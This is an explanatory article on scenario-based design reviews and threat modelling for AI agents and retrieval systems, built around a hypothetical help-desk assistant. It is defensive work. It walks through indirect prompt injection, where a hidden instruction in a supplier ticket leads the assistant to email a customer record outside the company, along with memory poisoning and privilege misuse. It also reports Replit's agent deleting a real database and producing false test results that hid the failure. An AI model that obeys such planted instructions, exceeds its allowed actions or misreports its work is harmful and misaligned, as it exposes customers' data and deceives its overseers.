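# Scenario-based design reviews for AI agents and retrieval-augmented systems

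## What a scenario-based design review is

A scenario-based design review is a structured examination of a system's design rather than its code or running behaviour. Reviewers take scenarios, which are short, concrete stories about events that could happen to the system, and work out part by part how the design would respond. Software engineers developed the practice in the 1990s to judge designs before they were built. Reviews of AI systems draw on this practice and on threat modelling, a similar method that security engineers developed separately to search systematically for what can go wrong in a system and decide what to do about it.

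A hypothetical help-desk assistant uses a language model to answer employees' questions. It searches an index of internal pages and supplier tickets, keeps a memory for each user, and can read customer records and send email. In one scenario, a supplier files a ticket with instructions hidden in the text, and the assistant reads the ticket while helping an employee and then emails a customer record outside the company. A scenario also states how the design should respond, which in this case is to keep the record inside the company.

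The review starts from a description of the design, a statement of what the system has to do well, and a set of scenarios, some of which the participants may write during the review. Someone who knows the design then traces a scenario's event through it, explaining which part the event reaches first, what that part does and what it passes on, while the others ask questions. The review produces a list of findings, which are recorded conclusions about how the design responds to a scenario. For the supplier ticket, one finding might be that nothing between the search index and the email function checks where an instruction came from.

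A scenario-based design review does not require a running system. In *Active Reviews for Intermediate Designs*, Clements (2000) describes using scenarios to "test" an architecture by analysis or thought experiment. In a code review, engineers read the program text and catch faults that no design diagram would show. *Scenario-Based Analysis of Software Architecture*, by Kazman, Abowd and colleagues, gives the example of a rule that no module may exceed 250 lines, which nobody can check by reasoning about the architecture. Red teaming and benchmark testing both need a running system, since red teamers attack it to find weaknesses and benchmark testers score its results on a fixed set of tasks.

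Design reviewers can argue that an assistant could be made to email out a record while the email function exists only on a diagram. They can't prove it, as a red team can by getting the working assistant to do it. Their argument is only as good as the description they work from. Kazman, Klein and Clements (2000), in *ATAM*, call any architecture analysis a "garbage-in-garbage-out process".

### From SAAM to ATAM

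A software architecture is the high-level arrangement of a system's components and the connections between them. In the early 1990s, developers made claims about their architectures that outsiders had no good way to check. *SAAM* (Kazman, Bass, Abowd and colleagues, 1994) quotes one team's claim that its user-interface components could be "reconfigured with minimal effort". Each team described its architecture in its own vocabulary, and few related it to the later work of maintaining the system.

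Their remedy was the Software Architecture Analysis Method (SAAM). The analyst divides the field's functions into a standard set, maps them onto the structure of each candidate architecture, chooses a quality to judge and concrete tasks that would test it, and assesses how well each architecture supports each task. In the 1994 paper, they apply SAAM to three environments for building user interfaces, using two specific modifications as the tasks to judge how easily developers could modify the results.

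The tasks soon became scenarios. Kazman and colleagues explain why a word like "modifiable" is too vague on its own. If an engineer can change the colours of an interface by editing a file but has to recompile the program to change the fonts, the system is modifiable for colours but not for fonts. Whether that is acceptable depends on which of the two its owner will want to change. They distinguish direct scenarios, which the architecture can already carry out, from indirect ones, which would require a change to it. For each indirect scenario, the analyst lists the components that would have to change. If many unrelated scenarios require changes to the same component, that component probably does too many jobs.

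Early work on SAAM concentrated on one quality at a time, but improving one quality often damages another. The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM) addresses that conflict. It comes from the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Kazman, Klein and colleagues there published an early account, *The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method* (1998), two years before the full report.

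ATAM has nine steps. In the first three, the evaluation leader explains the method, the project manager explains what the business needs from the system, and the architect presents the architecture. In the fourth, the architect names the approaches the design relies on, such as a backup processor, without analysing them yet. The fifth step produces a utility tree. Its root is "utility", meaning the overall goodness of the system. Qualities such as performance and security branch off from the root, and each branch ends in scenarios specific enough that a design could fail them. One scenario in the report's sample tree requires traffic to move to a second site in under three seconds after a power failure at the first. In the sixth step, the evaluators ask the architect how the chosen approaches would handle the most important scenarios.

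A wider group then joins, including users, maintainers and testers. In the seventh step, they brainstorm their own scenarios and vote on them. In the eighth, the architect traces the scenarios with the most votes through the design, and in the ninth, the evaluators present the results. The second round of scenarios is a check on the first, because the utility tree mostly reflects what the architects consider important. If the wider group raises many new concerns, the evaluators return to the fourth step and continue from there.

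ATAM has four main kinds of output. In ATAM, a "risk" is a decision about the design, not an event that might happen to it.

| Output | Meaning | Example in the ATAM report | Example for the help-desk assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | A decision that may cause trouble, or one that nobody has made yet | No clear rules for writing the business logic, so programmers may duplicate functions and make the system harder to change | Nobody has decided whether the assistant may email addresses outside the company |
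| Non-risk | A sound decision, with the assumptions it rests on | A one-second deadline is reasonable if messages arrive once a second, processing takes under 30 milliseconds and only one process has higher priority | One bad call cannot expose the whole customer table, provided the record function returns one record at a time |
| Sensitivity point | A property on which some quality closely depends | The confidentiality of a private network may depend on the number of bits of encryption | The accuracy of answers depends on how many passages the search supplies |
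| Trade-off point | A property on which two or more qualities depend | More encryption improves security and costs processing time | Having a person approve every outgoing email improves security and slows the service |

By the end of the review, the evaluators should have classed every sensitivity point and trade-off point as a risk or a non-risk. They record the non-risks too, because these can stop being valid if the design changes. For example, if someone later lets the record function return a hundred records at once, the team has to justify the non-risk classification again.

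The report's worked case, a battlefield control system, illustrates what tracing can reveal. One computer, the Commander, served up to 25 Soldier computers over a shared radio link of 9,600 bits per second, and if it failed, one designated Soldier took over. At the first meeting, the contractor was worried about changing message formats and offered no scenario about speed or failure. The evaluators asked what would happen when the Commander failed. Its replacement would have to download the mission plans and the environmental database, then collect orders, positions and inventories from 24 other Soldiers. The transfer would take about 216 seconds, and the link could carry nothing else in the meantime. The design also didn't provide a new backup after the first took over. Extra backups would keep the system running for longer, but each would add traffic to the link that already limited its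 speed, so the number of backups was a trade-off point between availability and performance.

Kazman and colleagues state that ten more Soldiers would add about 90 seconds and break a 300-second limit, which they had borrowed from the start-up requirement. But their own figures give 7.5 seconds per Soldier, so ten more would add 75 seconds, for a total of 291, which is within the limit. This discrepancy does little to weaken the finding that small changes in message traffic could upset the whole system. ATAM is meant to find risks early, and its designers say it does not try to predict behaviour precisely.

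The same analysis of availability and performance also revealed a worse problem, a security flaw the evaluators had not been looking for. The Commander and its single backup exchanged far more data than any other nodes, so an enemy could identify both from the traffic pattern, without decrypting a message, and target them.

### Reviewing an unfinished design

ATAM requires a whole architecture, but teams often want advice on a part they have only half designed. Clements had a client in this position, whose draft covered a set of input and output services. The draft gave the programs' names, parameter types and rough meaning, but not what errors they might raise or what would happen if another program called them at the wrong moment.

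His method, Active Reviews for Intermediate Designs (ARID), takes its scenarios from ATAM and its exercises from active design reviews, which David Parnas and David Weiss described in 1985. Active design reviews make reviewers use the design, because it is too easy to answer "yes" when asked whether it is adequate. In ARID, the designer presents the draft, and the engineers who will depend on it propose scenarios and vote on them. The engineers then work together to write code or pseudocode that uses the design's services to solve the scenarios with the most votes. The designer may not help unless the group gets stuck and the facilitator has to allow it. The scribe then records an issue, because other engineers would probably get stuck at the same place.

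Clements reports a single trial, in which twelve reviewers spent a day and a half and collected about two dozen issues, only a few of them discrepancies in the design. That is thin evidence, and ARID was meant to show whether engineers could use a design, not whether an outsider could abuse it. Still, the exercise seems to work for abuse scenarios too. Reviewers of a half-designed help-desk assistant could write out each call the supplier's ticket would have to trigger, and they would soon learn whether anyone had decided who may receive email.

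### Threat modelling

The architecture methods gave less guidance on attackers. In 2000, Kazman and colleagues had developed detailed characterisations of performance, modifiability and availability, but were still working on security. Their three types of scenario covered intended use, expected growth and extreme change, and none was specifically about misuse.

Threat modelling developed in response to that gap. Adam Shostack, who worked on it at Microsoft, organises it around four questions, the first of which is "What are we working on?" Teams commonly answer with a data flow diagram, which shows the people and outside systems that interact with the system, the processes that handle its data, the stores that hold it, and the flows between them. They then mark trust boundaries, the points where data or control passes between parts they trust to different degrees. On the help-desk assistant's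 diagram, one boundary lies between the supplier's ticket form and the search index, because anyone with access to the form can put text into the index.

The second question is "What can go wrong?" In 1999 Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg at Microsoft offered STRIDE, a memory aid for answering it. Its letters stand for six categories of threat, and the threats in each category violate a property that a secure system should have.

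| Category | Property it violates | Example for the help-desk assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | An outsider files a ticket under a real supplier's name |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters an internal page so that the assistant gives false advice |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A record goes out by email, and no log shows whose request caused it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A customer record reaches an outside address |
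| Denial of service | Availability | A ticket sends the assistant into an endless round of searches |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A supplier who may only file tickets gets the assistant to read customer records |

The supplier's ticket belongs in at least two of these rows, information disclosure and elevation of privilege. The harm comes from the combination of steps, so a reviewer who examines each component separately can miss it.

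Shostack's third and fourth questions are "What are we going to do about it?" and "Did we do a good job?" Kazman and colleagues might suggest remedies to a client, but they did not count this as an integral part of ATAM. A threat model, by contrast, is unfinished without an answer to the third question. The answer is usually a set of controls, which are measures that prevent, limit or detect a step on the way to harm. To answer the fourth question, the team must check both the controls and its own analysis.

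### Agents, retrieval and hidden instructions

A language model takes in text and produces more text. On its own, it cannot consult a company's files or send a message. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the model is given passages from a document store before it answers. In the help-desk assistant, indexing software splits pages and tickets into passages. When an employee asks why the third-floor printer is offline, the search software finds the passages that best match the question and gives them to the model with the question.

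An agent is a system in which a language model chooses steps and calls tools to reach a goal. A tool is a function or outside service, such as one that queries a database or sends email. The model only writes a request in an agreed format, and the program around it runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then reads the updated input and writes its next step. This repeats until the model writes a final answer or the program stops it.

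The developer's instructions, the employee's question, the passages from the index and the results from the tools all reach the model as text, and no label in that text reliably settles which parts the model should obey. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in content the model will read, such as a document or email, and the model follows them. For example, the assistant may obey a sentence in a supplier's ticket that tells it to look up a customer and email the record to a certain address. The supplier never has to talk to the assistant, because an employee's innocent question about a printer brings the ticket up from the index. The attack needs no stolen password. The search returns a relevant ticket, and the lookup and email tools execute the program's calls correctly.

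### What AI changes in threat modelling

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* lists three ways AI systems differ from the software that engineers developed threat modelling for: they are nondeterministic, they are biased towards following instructions, and their tools and memory can extend the effects of a failure. The paper argues for these differences but offers no measurements to support them.

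Nondeterministic systems can produce different outputs from the same input, so reviewers have to consider a range of behaviour, including outcomes that are rare and severe. This strains ATAM's way of tracing, in which the architect explains what each component will do next, because the architect cannot know what the model will do when it reads the ticket. The architect can list what the model could do with its available tools, and the reviewers can trace the harmful actions on that list. Even rare outcomes matter when an attacker can try repeatedly. If the hidden instruction works one time in a hundred, a supplier who files a hundred such tickets, each of which the assistant reads once, has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

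Some of the bad outcomes don't require an attacker. Microsoft wants threat models to also cover accidents, such as a user mistaking a confident wrong answer for expert judgement. Scenarios suit accidents well because reviewers can trace "an employee follows the assistant's mistaken advice and deletes a shared folder" the same way they trace an attack.

Developers build models to be helpful and compliant, which biases them towards following instructions. Of the three characteristics, this bias matters most for the supplier's ticket, because even a perfectly repeatable model could obey the hidden instruction every time. Microsoft contrasts this with traditional software, which treats untrusted input as data, although attackers have long inserted database commands through web forms. Programmers can reliably prevent that by sending the command and the user's values to the database separately,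 but nobody has shown an equally dependable way to separate instructions from data inside the text that a language model reads. Microsoft therefore treats the assembly of the prompt as a separate security boundary. At this step, software combines instructions, memory and outside content into the model's input, and a data flow diagram that shows the model as a single box hides the boundary.

The damage depends on the assistant's tools and memory. An assistant without tools that obeyed the ticket would only show an employee a strange paragraph, but one with access to customer records and email can cause a data breach before the employee has finished reading. If the assistant saves the supplier's instruction to memory as a note about the user, the note can influence a conversation weeks later, even after someone has deleted the ticket.

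## Preparing the review: people, timing and system description

Reviewers can trace the supplier's ticket only through the parts of the assistant that someone has described to them. If the description leaves out the assistant's memory, nobody will ask what a supplier could plant there. Most of the preparation is therefore collecting facts about the system, which no one person knows in full.

### Who takes part

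The group should be small. Packt's *Who should participate?* suggests four to six people, some from outside engineering. Barking Iguana's *The Workshop* calls for a facilitator, at least two developers who know the system and someone from operations. Both are practitioners' rules of thumb. A review of an agent that reads company data needs six roles, and in a small team one person may hold two of them.

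The designer explains the design and traces each scenario through it, as the architect does in ATAM. The security reviewer knows how attackers work and asks what a hostile supplier or employee could do at each step. Different people should fill these two roles. In ATAM's battlefield case, nobody asked what would happen when the Commander failed until outsiders did.

The data owner decides who may read and change a body of data. The European standards body ETSI calls this role the "data custodian", and its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) notes that one system can have several. The help-desk assistant has at least three, for the internal pages, the supplier tickets and the customer records. The designer knows that tickets go into the index, but the owner of the ticket system may be the only one who knows who can file them.

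The operator will run the assistant and knows which accounts its tools use, what the logs record and how to switch a tool off. If the company rents its language model, the operator also passes on what the provider has disclosed. ETSI requires developers to tell operators about threats the developers cannot resolve, so that operators can include them in their own threat models.

The facilitator keeps the discussion on the scenario. Barking Iguana recommends a facilitator who does not identify threats, whereas in Microsoft's *Walkthrough*, an account of one team's first threat modelling meeting, the architect ran the meeting. A separate facilitator seems safer, since an architect running the meeting can unintentionally steer the group past a weak part of the design. The scribe records the findings and the questions nobody can answer, such as who may receive the assistant's email.

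People on the business side need to answer some of those questions. *A Guide to Threat Modelling for Developers* says product owners know what a service is worth and what losing or exposing its data would cost the company. Packt adds compliance staff, who know what customers have agreed to. Neither group has to sit through every trace, but both are needed when the reviewers decide what the assistant must never do.

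### When to hold it, and when to hold it again

The team in Microsoft's *Walkthrough* met after gathering the users' requirements, as it began work on the architecture. At that point a team has a design to examine and little to undo. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* describes adding security during design as much cheaper and less risky than adding it later. Restricting the assistant's email to internal addresses takes one line in a draft. After launch, someone would have to find and rework every task that relied on outside email.

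Microsoft also warns that threat modelling works only when it reflects how the system really operates, not the simplified version in the design documents. A team cannot meet that standard before it has built anything, so it makes sense to hold the main review at the design stage and a shorter check before launch. In that check, the operator compares the system description with the accounts, permissions and prompts actually in place.

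Thoughtworks' *Agile Threat Modelling* limits a session to 90 minutes, including ten for drawing the system. That is enough time to draw boxes and arrows but not to find out who can edit each source, so the designer and the data owners should write the description beforehand and use the meeting to correct it. A 90-minute session will cover only part of an agent, perhaps the route from the ticket form to the email tool. An ETSI guide suggests that organisations screen proposed AI systems with checklists and escalate only the high-impact ones to a full assessment by security, legal, compliance and business staff.

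A finished review goes out of date when the system changes. ETSI's standard requires threat modelling to address the risks of any new or updated setting, at any stage of the system's life. Taken literally, that would cover the colour of the chat window. Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, names new tools, new data sources and new capabilities as the changes that matter. For an agent, five kinds of change should reopen the review:

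- **A new tool.** Text that was harmless yesterday can have an effect today. A hidden instruction to reset a password does nothing until the assistant has a tool that resets passwords.
- **A new data source.** Each source brings its own writers. If the team indexes a shared mailbox, anyone who knows the address can put text in front of the model.
- **A new permission.** The diagram stays the same when an administrator lets the record tool read payment details, but a successful attack then costs more.
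- **More autonomy.** The team might remove an approval step, or let the assistant work through tickets overnight. With no employee present, nobody can notice a strange action, and there is no employee whose own permissions could limit it.
- **A new model.** Every box and arrow remains in place, but the new model may follow hidden instructions more readily than the old one. ETSI advises developers to treat a major update as a new version and test it again. Reviewers need to reopen only the findings that relied on how the old model behaved.

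The last of these can happen without any action by the company, because a provider may update a rented model. ETSI therefore recommends that providers offer previews and versioned interfaces. It also recommends logging changes to system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model. These prompts are easy to edit without anyone regarding the edit as a design change.

A new review does not always have to start from the beginning. *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, a playbook for a method designed for agents, tells teams that add a component to restart from the analysis of the architecture. They return to the first step only if a significant architectural change comes with a change in the business context or in the risk the company will accept. The playbook also calls for an update after a security incident or near miss. It is less clear about routine reviews, setting quarterly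 reviews as the minimum in one place and reserving them for high-risk systems in another. ETSI's guide bases the interval on risk, from continuous or daily attention for high-risk systems to once a year for low-risk ones.

### What the system description must show

An ordinary data flow diagram of the assistant would show a supplier, an employee, a program, a model, several data stores and a mail server, with ticket text reaching the model. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* calls for teams to map more during design, including prompt construction, memory access, tool permissions and human approval points. The supplier's ticket shows why each of these matters.

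**Prompt assembly.** The description should list, in order, everything that goes into the model's input, along with the software that adds each item and any changes that software makes to it. Microsoft warns that "trust assumptions quietly accumulate" during retrieval, transformation and reuse. For example, if the software summarizes long tickets before adding them to the input, the summary of a supplier's ticket looks like the company's own text.

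**Writers.** For each indexed source, the description should name everyone who can put text into it, directly or through another system. *Worked Example*, a companion to the MAESTRO playbook, is a careful analysis that misses this. It models a customer-support agent much like the help-desk assistant. Its table of flows lists the origin, destination, data and sensitivity of each flow, but not who wrote the text. Customers are in an "Untrusted" zone, yet the stores that hold past support tickets have a "High" trust level. The example does include poisoned documents, but it attributes them to an insider or an attacker with write access to the document store. A customer without that access might be able to poison the store by filing a ticket.

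Checks on the connection don't solve this problem. For every point where data crosses a trust boundary, the playbook has reviewers ask whether the system verifies the caller's identity and permission, validates the input, encrypts the traffic and logs the crossing. A supplier could sign in and file an ordinary-looking ticket that passes all of these checks but still contains an instruction.

**Memory.** The description should treat saving a note to memory and reading it back as separate flows, because weeks may pass between them. It should say what can trigger a save, who can see and delete the notes, and how long they last. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) adds that memory lets an attacker shape the system's behaviour gradually instead of having to succeed within a single prompt.

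**Permissions and identity.** For each tool, the description should record whose account it uses and what that account allows, which is often more than the designer intends to use. ETSI requires developers and operators to grant only the permissions that the system needs to function. *Agentic AI* (2025), from the non-profit security foundation OWASP, describes the risk of a "confused deputy", an agent that has more privileges than its user and can be tricked into using them. For example, an employee may sign in to the chat window under her own name, but if the assistant then queries the customer database with its own account, the database receives only the assistant's identity and can't check whether she is allowed to open the record. The MAESTRO playbook has teams mark every point where a user's identity is lost in this way.

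A list of separate permissions is still incomplete. OWASP notes that an agent can chain tools in unexpected ways and so get around restrictions that hold for each tool alone. In a support system, for example, permission to read a record and permission to send an email may each be reasonable, but an agent could combine them.

**Approval points.** The description should say which actions need a person's approval, what that person sees, and which software blocks each action until that person approves it. A prompt instruction to ask first is not enforcement, since a hidden instruction can override it.

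**Outbound channels.** A customer record can leave the place where the company stores it by email, but also through the answer on the employee's screen, the request to an outside model provider and the logs. Schneider checks whether any kind of session can read private data, take in text from untrusted sources and send data out, a combination that the programmer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta". The help-desk assistant can do all three in every session.

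### Three ways to divide the system

A reviewer needs a way to divide the system into parts to avoid overlooking any. OWASP's reference architecture divides it into the components that engineers deploy. An application contains the agent's code and accepts requests in ordinary language. It uses one or more language models and calls services, which may be built-in functions, local tools or outside systems. Supporting services store the long-term memory and the content for retrieval. A system with several agents also includes communication between them and sometimes an agent that coordinates the others.

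OWASP's division into components is a good basis for an inventory of permissions because components have owners and accounts. Its weakness is that the application box covers too much. OWASP notes that most developers build capabilities such as planning into the agent's software instead of running them as separate services, so the step that combines the supplier's text with the developers' instructions is somewhere inside that box.

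In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, Huang (2025) presents MAESTRO, which divides the technology stack into seven layers. He published it on the blog of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The bottom layer is the foundation models. Above it are data operations, which covers databases and retrieval; agent frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build agents; deployment and infrastructure, the servers and networks; and evaluation and observability, which covers testing and monitoring. Security and compliance runs vertically through all the other layers. The top layer is the agent ecosystem, where agents interact with users and business applications.

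MAESTRO covers parts of the system that a review of the conversation alone would miss. For example, reviewers have to ask whether customer details leak through the monitoring dashboard. But the layers don't show the order of events, and the supplier's ticket passes through several of them, so Huang adds a separate step to look for threats that cross layers. The data operations layer also groups internal pages, which employees write, with supplier tickets, which outsiders write, and a reviewer of this assistant needs to keep them apart. The layers' contents aren't settled either. Huang's threats under security and compliance all concern AI agents that do security work, while the playbook uses the same layer for sign-in, access rules and the management of passwords and keys.

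Schneider, a security consultant, follows the route of an attack through the agent. He uses five zones:

1. Input surfaces are all the channels that bring text to the agent, including retrieved documents and the descriptions of its tools.
2. Planning and reasoning is where the agent interprets its goal and chooses its next step.
3. Tool execution covers the calls that the agent makes to databases, email and other services.
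4. Memory and state includes the current conversation, intermediate results and anything the agent keeps for later.
5. Inter-agent communication covers messages between agents, so for the help-desk assistant this zone is empty.

The zones suit the ticket because a reviewer can ask where the text enters, what it triggers and where it goes next. They don't cover servers, logs or monitoring, so Schneider ends his procedure by going through MAESTRO's layers. The employee's question and the supplier's ticket are both inputs, so a reviewer still has to record who wrote each one.

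| Part of the assistant | OWASP's architecture | MAESTRO | Schneider's zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier tickets in the index | Supporting service | Data operations | Input surfaces |
| Prompt assembly | Inside the application | Split between data operations (templates) and agent frameworks (workflow) | Between input surfaces and planning |
| User memory | Supporting service | Data operations | Memory and state |
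| Record lookup and email | Services | Agent frameworks | Tool execution |
| Logs | No separate component | Evaluation and observability | No zone |
| Servers and network | No separate component | Deployment and infrastructure | No zone |

Schneider supports his zones with experience from his own reviews, not with a trial against the alternatives. Huang also argues for MAESTRO without such a trial, by pointing to what older methods omit. For a team with one short session, the zones are probably the best first drawing because they make the path visible. The team can then use OWASP's components as the inventory and MAESTRO's layers as a checklist for what the drawing left out. None of the three methods includes the question of who can write to each source, so the system description needs a column for that whichever method the team uses.

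### Assets and "never do" boundaries

Microsoft advises teams to identify what they want to protect before they think about attacks. In the help-desk assistant, the obvious assets are the customer records and the passwords and keys for the assistant's accounts. Others are easier to forget. The developers' instructions, the index and the memory notes all influence what the model does, so an attacker who changes them gains some control over it. The emails matter because they go out in the company's name. Employees' trust in the answers is also an asset, and Microsoft thinks teams often under-protect such abstract assets, although failures there do the most lasting damage.

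The MAESTRO playbook follows each asset from creation to deletion. In a retrieval system, deleting the original record can leave copies elsewhere. In *Worked Example*, the company deletes a customer's data from its main database at the customer's request, but copies remain in the search index and can appear in later answers. A deleted supplier ticket can also remain in the search index and in memory notes.

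Microsoft then asks what actions the system should never take, whatever the benefit. The answers are "never do" boundaries. They should name outcomes and leave the mechanism open, so that the group can agree on them before anyone argues about filters or approval screens. The help-desk assistant must never:

- send any part of a customer record to an address outside the company
- show an employee a record that the employee could not open without the assistant
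- use a tool because text in a ticket, page, record or memory note told it to
- save a supplier's instruction as a note about a user

A boundary can rule out a feature. If the company can't find a dependable way to keep records from leaving while the assistant emails suppliers, it should drop the supplier emails. Microsoft takes the same view of any feature that a team cannot defend without unacceptable harm.

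### The help-desk assistant in full

The company, which is still designing the assistant, will run the program, the index and the memory store on its own servers and rent the language model from an outside provider. Employees will sign in to a chat window with their company accounts. Most will ask about printers and passwords, but customer-support staff will also ask why a particular customer cannot sign in, so the assistant needs the record tool. The email tool will send instructions to employees and updates on open tickets.

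When a question arrives, the program searches the index and fetches the employee's memory notes. It then builds the model's input from the developers' instructions, the notes, the best-matching passages and the question, in that order. The input doesn't mark which passages came from suppliers. The model can call tools to search again, look up a customer record, send an email or save a memory note. The program runs each call immediately, with no limit on the number of rounds. The draft contains no approval points. The log records each tool call and its time, but not the employee whose question led to it.

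The trust levels below depend on who can change or influence the text, not on how secret it is. Text has high trust if only the developers can change it, medium trust if employees can, and low trust if anyone outside the company can influence it. A store or message has the same trust level as its least trusted source.

| Flow | Who can write or influence the text | Trust | What the assistant may do |
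|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' instructions to prompt | The development team | High | Read them; the model cannot change them |
| Question to prompt | Any employee with a company account | Medium | Read it |
| Internal pages to index to prompt | Any employee | Medium | Search every page under its own account, including pages the employee cannot open |
| Supplier tickets to index to prompt | Anyone with access to the ticket form, including outside suppliers | Low | Search every ticket under its own account |
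| Memory notes to prompt | The model, which can save any text it has read | Low | Read and write the current employee's notes without approval |
| Customer records to prompt | Sales staff, and customers, who can edit their contact details | Low | Look up any customer under its own account, one record per call |
| Prompt to model provider | Everyone named in the rows above | Low | Send the whole prompt outside the company |
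| Email to recipient | The model, which chooses the address and the text | Low | Send to any address under its own account without approval |
| Answer to employee's screen | The model | Low | Display any text |

The customer records are secret, and they are also untrusted because a customer could type an instruction into an address field. The memory notes have low trust because the model may copy a ticket into the memory store, even though no supplier can open it.

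Four questions remain open in the draft. Nobody has decided whether the assistant may email addresses outside the company, and the tool currently accepts any address. Nobody has specified when the indexing software removes a deleted ticket, how long memory notes last, or whether employees can see what the assistant has saved about them.

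## Writing and ranking scenarios

With the system description finished, the reviewers know who can write to each of the help-desk assistant's sources and what each tool can do. They now need events to trace through that description. "An attacker uses prompt injection to steal data" is too vague, because one reviewer may picture an employee typing a trick question into the chat window while another pictures a poisoned ticket. They could agree that the design is safe while thinking of different attacks.

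### The six parts of a scenario

The Software Engineering Institute, which developed ATAM, teaches architects to write quality-attribute scenarios in six parts. Each scenario tests one quality of a system, such as security or speed.

| Part | Meaning | The supplier's ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The person or system that causes the event | A supplier who can sign in to the ticket form and has no other access to the company's systems |
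| Stimulus | The event itself | The supplier files a ticket about a broken printer, with a hidden instruction to look up a named customer and email the record to an outside address |
| Artefact | The parts of the system that the event reaches | The index, the prompt assembly, the record tool and the email tool |
| Environment | The conditions at the time | On a normal working day, a customer-support employee asks about the printer, and the search returns the ticket |
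| Response | What the design should do | The assistant answers the printer question, keeps the customer record inside the company and logs the attempt |
| Response measure | How to tell whether the design did it | No part of the record leaves by email, even if the model follows the instruction every time, and the operator can trace the attempt to the ticket within an hour |

The vague sentence has only a source and a stimulus, and both are too broad to trace. It has no response measure, so reviewers have no agreed way to conclude that the design failed.

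Small changes to the environment can change the result. If a warehouse employee asks about the printer, a check on that employee's permissions would block the record lookup, and the reviewers might decide the design is safe. If a customer-support employee asks, the same check would allow the lookup, because support staff are allowed to open customer records. The team should choose the employee whose permissions help the supplier most.

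The measure assumes that the model obeys the hidden instruction. If the team had instead required the model to refuse 99 times in 100, nobody could judge from a diagram whether it would. Microsoft favours architectural controls that assume the model may misunderstand what someone intended. Because the measure assumes obedience, the reviewers have to look for such controls in the software around the model.

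A team that has one complete scenario can write others by changing one part at a time. For example, it could change the source to a customer who types the instruction into an address field, or change the environment so that the assistant works through tickets overnight.

### Starting from the attacker

Software teams often describe intended behaviour in use cases, which set out how a user reaches a goal with the system. A misuse case describes a use that the system should prevent. Some engineers treat "abuse case" as a synonym, while others keep it for deliberate harm. Reviewers can find misuse cases by asking who would gain from misusing each ordinary use case. For example, a customer-support employee who looks up customers when they cannot sign in could also look up a neighbour out of curiosity. If an assistant emails employees instructions for resetting their passwords, an outsider who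 could influence that email might insert a link to a fake sign-in page.

Working through the use cases covers every function the team has listed, but it can leave the attacker undefined. Designers often invent a persona, a detailed fictional user, to keep real users' needs in mind. In the "persona non grata" technique, which Jane Cleland-Huang described in 2014, they invent an unwanted user in the same detail. For the help-desk assistant, this might be a printer supplier whose contract ends in March. He has a login for the ticket form and also works for a competitor that would like the customer list. He knows from past jobs how employees word their questions, so he can write a ticket that the search is likely to return.

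Schneider applies the technique to agents as well as people. The team lists what each agent can reach, its privileges and the trust boundaries it sits on. It then considers how the agent could do harm without an attacker and how an attacker could turn it against its own user. Schneider says teams tend to forget the second case. For example, a supplier who hijacks the help-desk assistant can use its access to every customer record.

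Schneider then writes each attacker's goal as an "evil user story", modelled on the short statements that product teams use for ordinary features. One for the supplier would be:

> As a supplier with a ticket login, I want the assistant to email me a customer's record, so that I can pass it to a competitor.

The persona gives the starting point, the goal gives the outcome to trace, and the final clause gives the impact reviewers need for ranking. Schneider suspects that a story is only a worry if nobody can attach a persona to it. The format is short enough for a group to collect many stories quickly, but it leaves out the environment, the response and the measure, so the team has to expand any story it decides to trace.

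### Learning from past incidents

Incidents at other companies are useful because reviewers don't have to argue that they could happen. OWASP lists two involving coding agents. Replit's agent invented a fake database, deleted the real one and produced false test results that hid the failure. OWASP attributes this to poor separation between the test and production environments, tools that ran without isolation, and unvalidated prompts. In the other, an attacker inserted a destructive instruction into the code repository of Amazon's Q agent. Amazon unknowingly published it in an update that affected thousands of developers, but the instruction failed to run as intended.

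To reuse an incident, reviewers should keep its cause and replace its details. For example, the help-desk assistant has no tool for deleting databases, but if its developers tested a new version against the live mail server, that version could send hundreds of employees a notice about an outage that never happened.

The Amazon incident raises doubt about whether the developers' instructions deserve the high trust that the system description gives them. An outsider can change those instructions too if the development team accepts the outsider's contribution without reading it closely.

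Published incidents cover only failures that have already happened and become public, so a company that gives its assistant an unusual tool may find no precedent for what could go wrong.

### OWASP's decision path

A team with no attacker or incident in mind can start from what its agent can do. OWASP's decision path has six questions, and each "yes" answer selects families of threats to consider.

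| Question | Threat families that a "yes" selects | Answer for the help-desk assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent decide for itself which steps to take? | Manipulated goals; misaligned or deceptive behaviour; actions that nobody can trace | Yes, the model chooses the tool calls |
| Does it rely on stored memory? | Poisoned memory; false information that builds on itself | Yes, it keeps notes on each user |
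| Does it act through tools or outside systems? | Tool misuse; compromised privileges; resource overload; unexpected code execution; abuse of agent protocols; supply-chain attacks | Yes, it reads records and sends email |
| Does it rely on authentication? | Impersonation of users or agents | Yes, employees sign in with company accounts |
| Does it need people in order to work? | Overwhelmed human reviewers; manipulation of users | Yes, employees read and act on its answers |
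| Does it rely on several interacting agents? | Poisoned messages between agents; human attacks on groups of agents; rogue agents | No |

The path works better as a prompt for ideas than as a filter. The help-desk assistant is fairly simple, yet its five "yes" answers select 14 of OWASP's 17 families. Some of these families do not apply. For instance, the assistant has no tool that runs code, so the team can rule out unexpected code execution with a one-line explanation. The answers can also change with the design. The draft has no approval steps, so an attacker cannot overwhelm an approver with requests, but adding one for email would make that possible.

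OWASP leaves most weaknesses of retrieval to a separate guide, and none of the six questions covers retrieval directly. This omission is serious for the help-desk assistant, which receives the supplier's text through the index. A team with a retrieval system should add a seventh question: can anyone outside the team write text that the agent retrieves?

OWASP also gives short examples under each family. In one, an attacker manipulates a customer-service agent into extracting valuable customer records and sending them through an automated email system. This example resembles the supplier's ticket but leaves out how the attacker gets in and how the system responds, so the team has to supply both from its own system description.

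### Accidents and overreliance

Attack methods produce lists of attacks, so accidents need separate attention. Microsoft describes three common patterns, and each suggests a scenario for the help-desk assistant:

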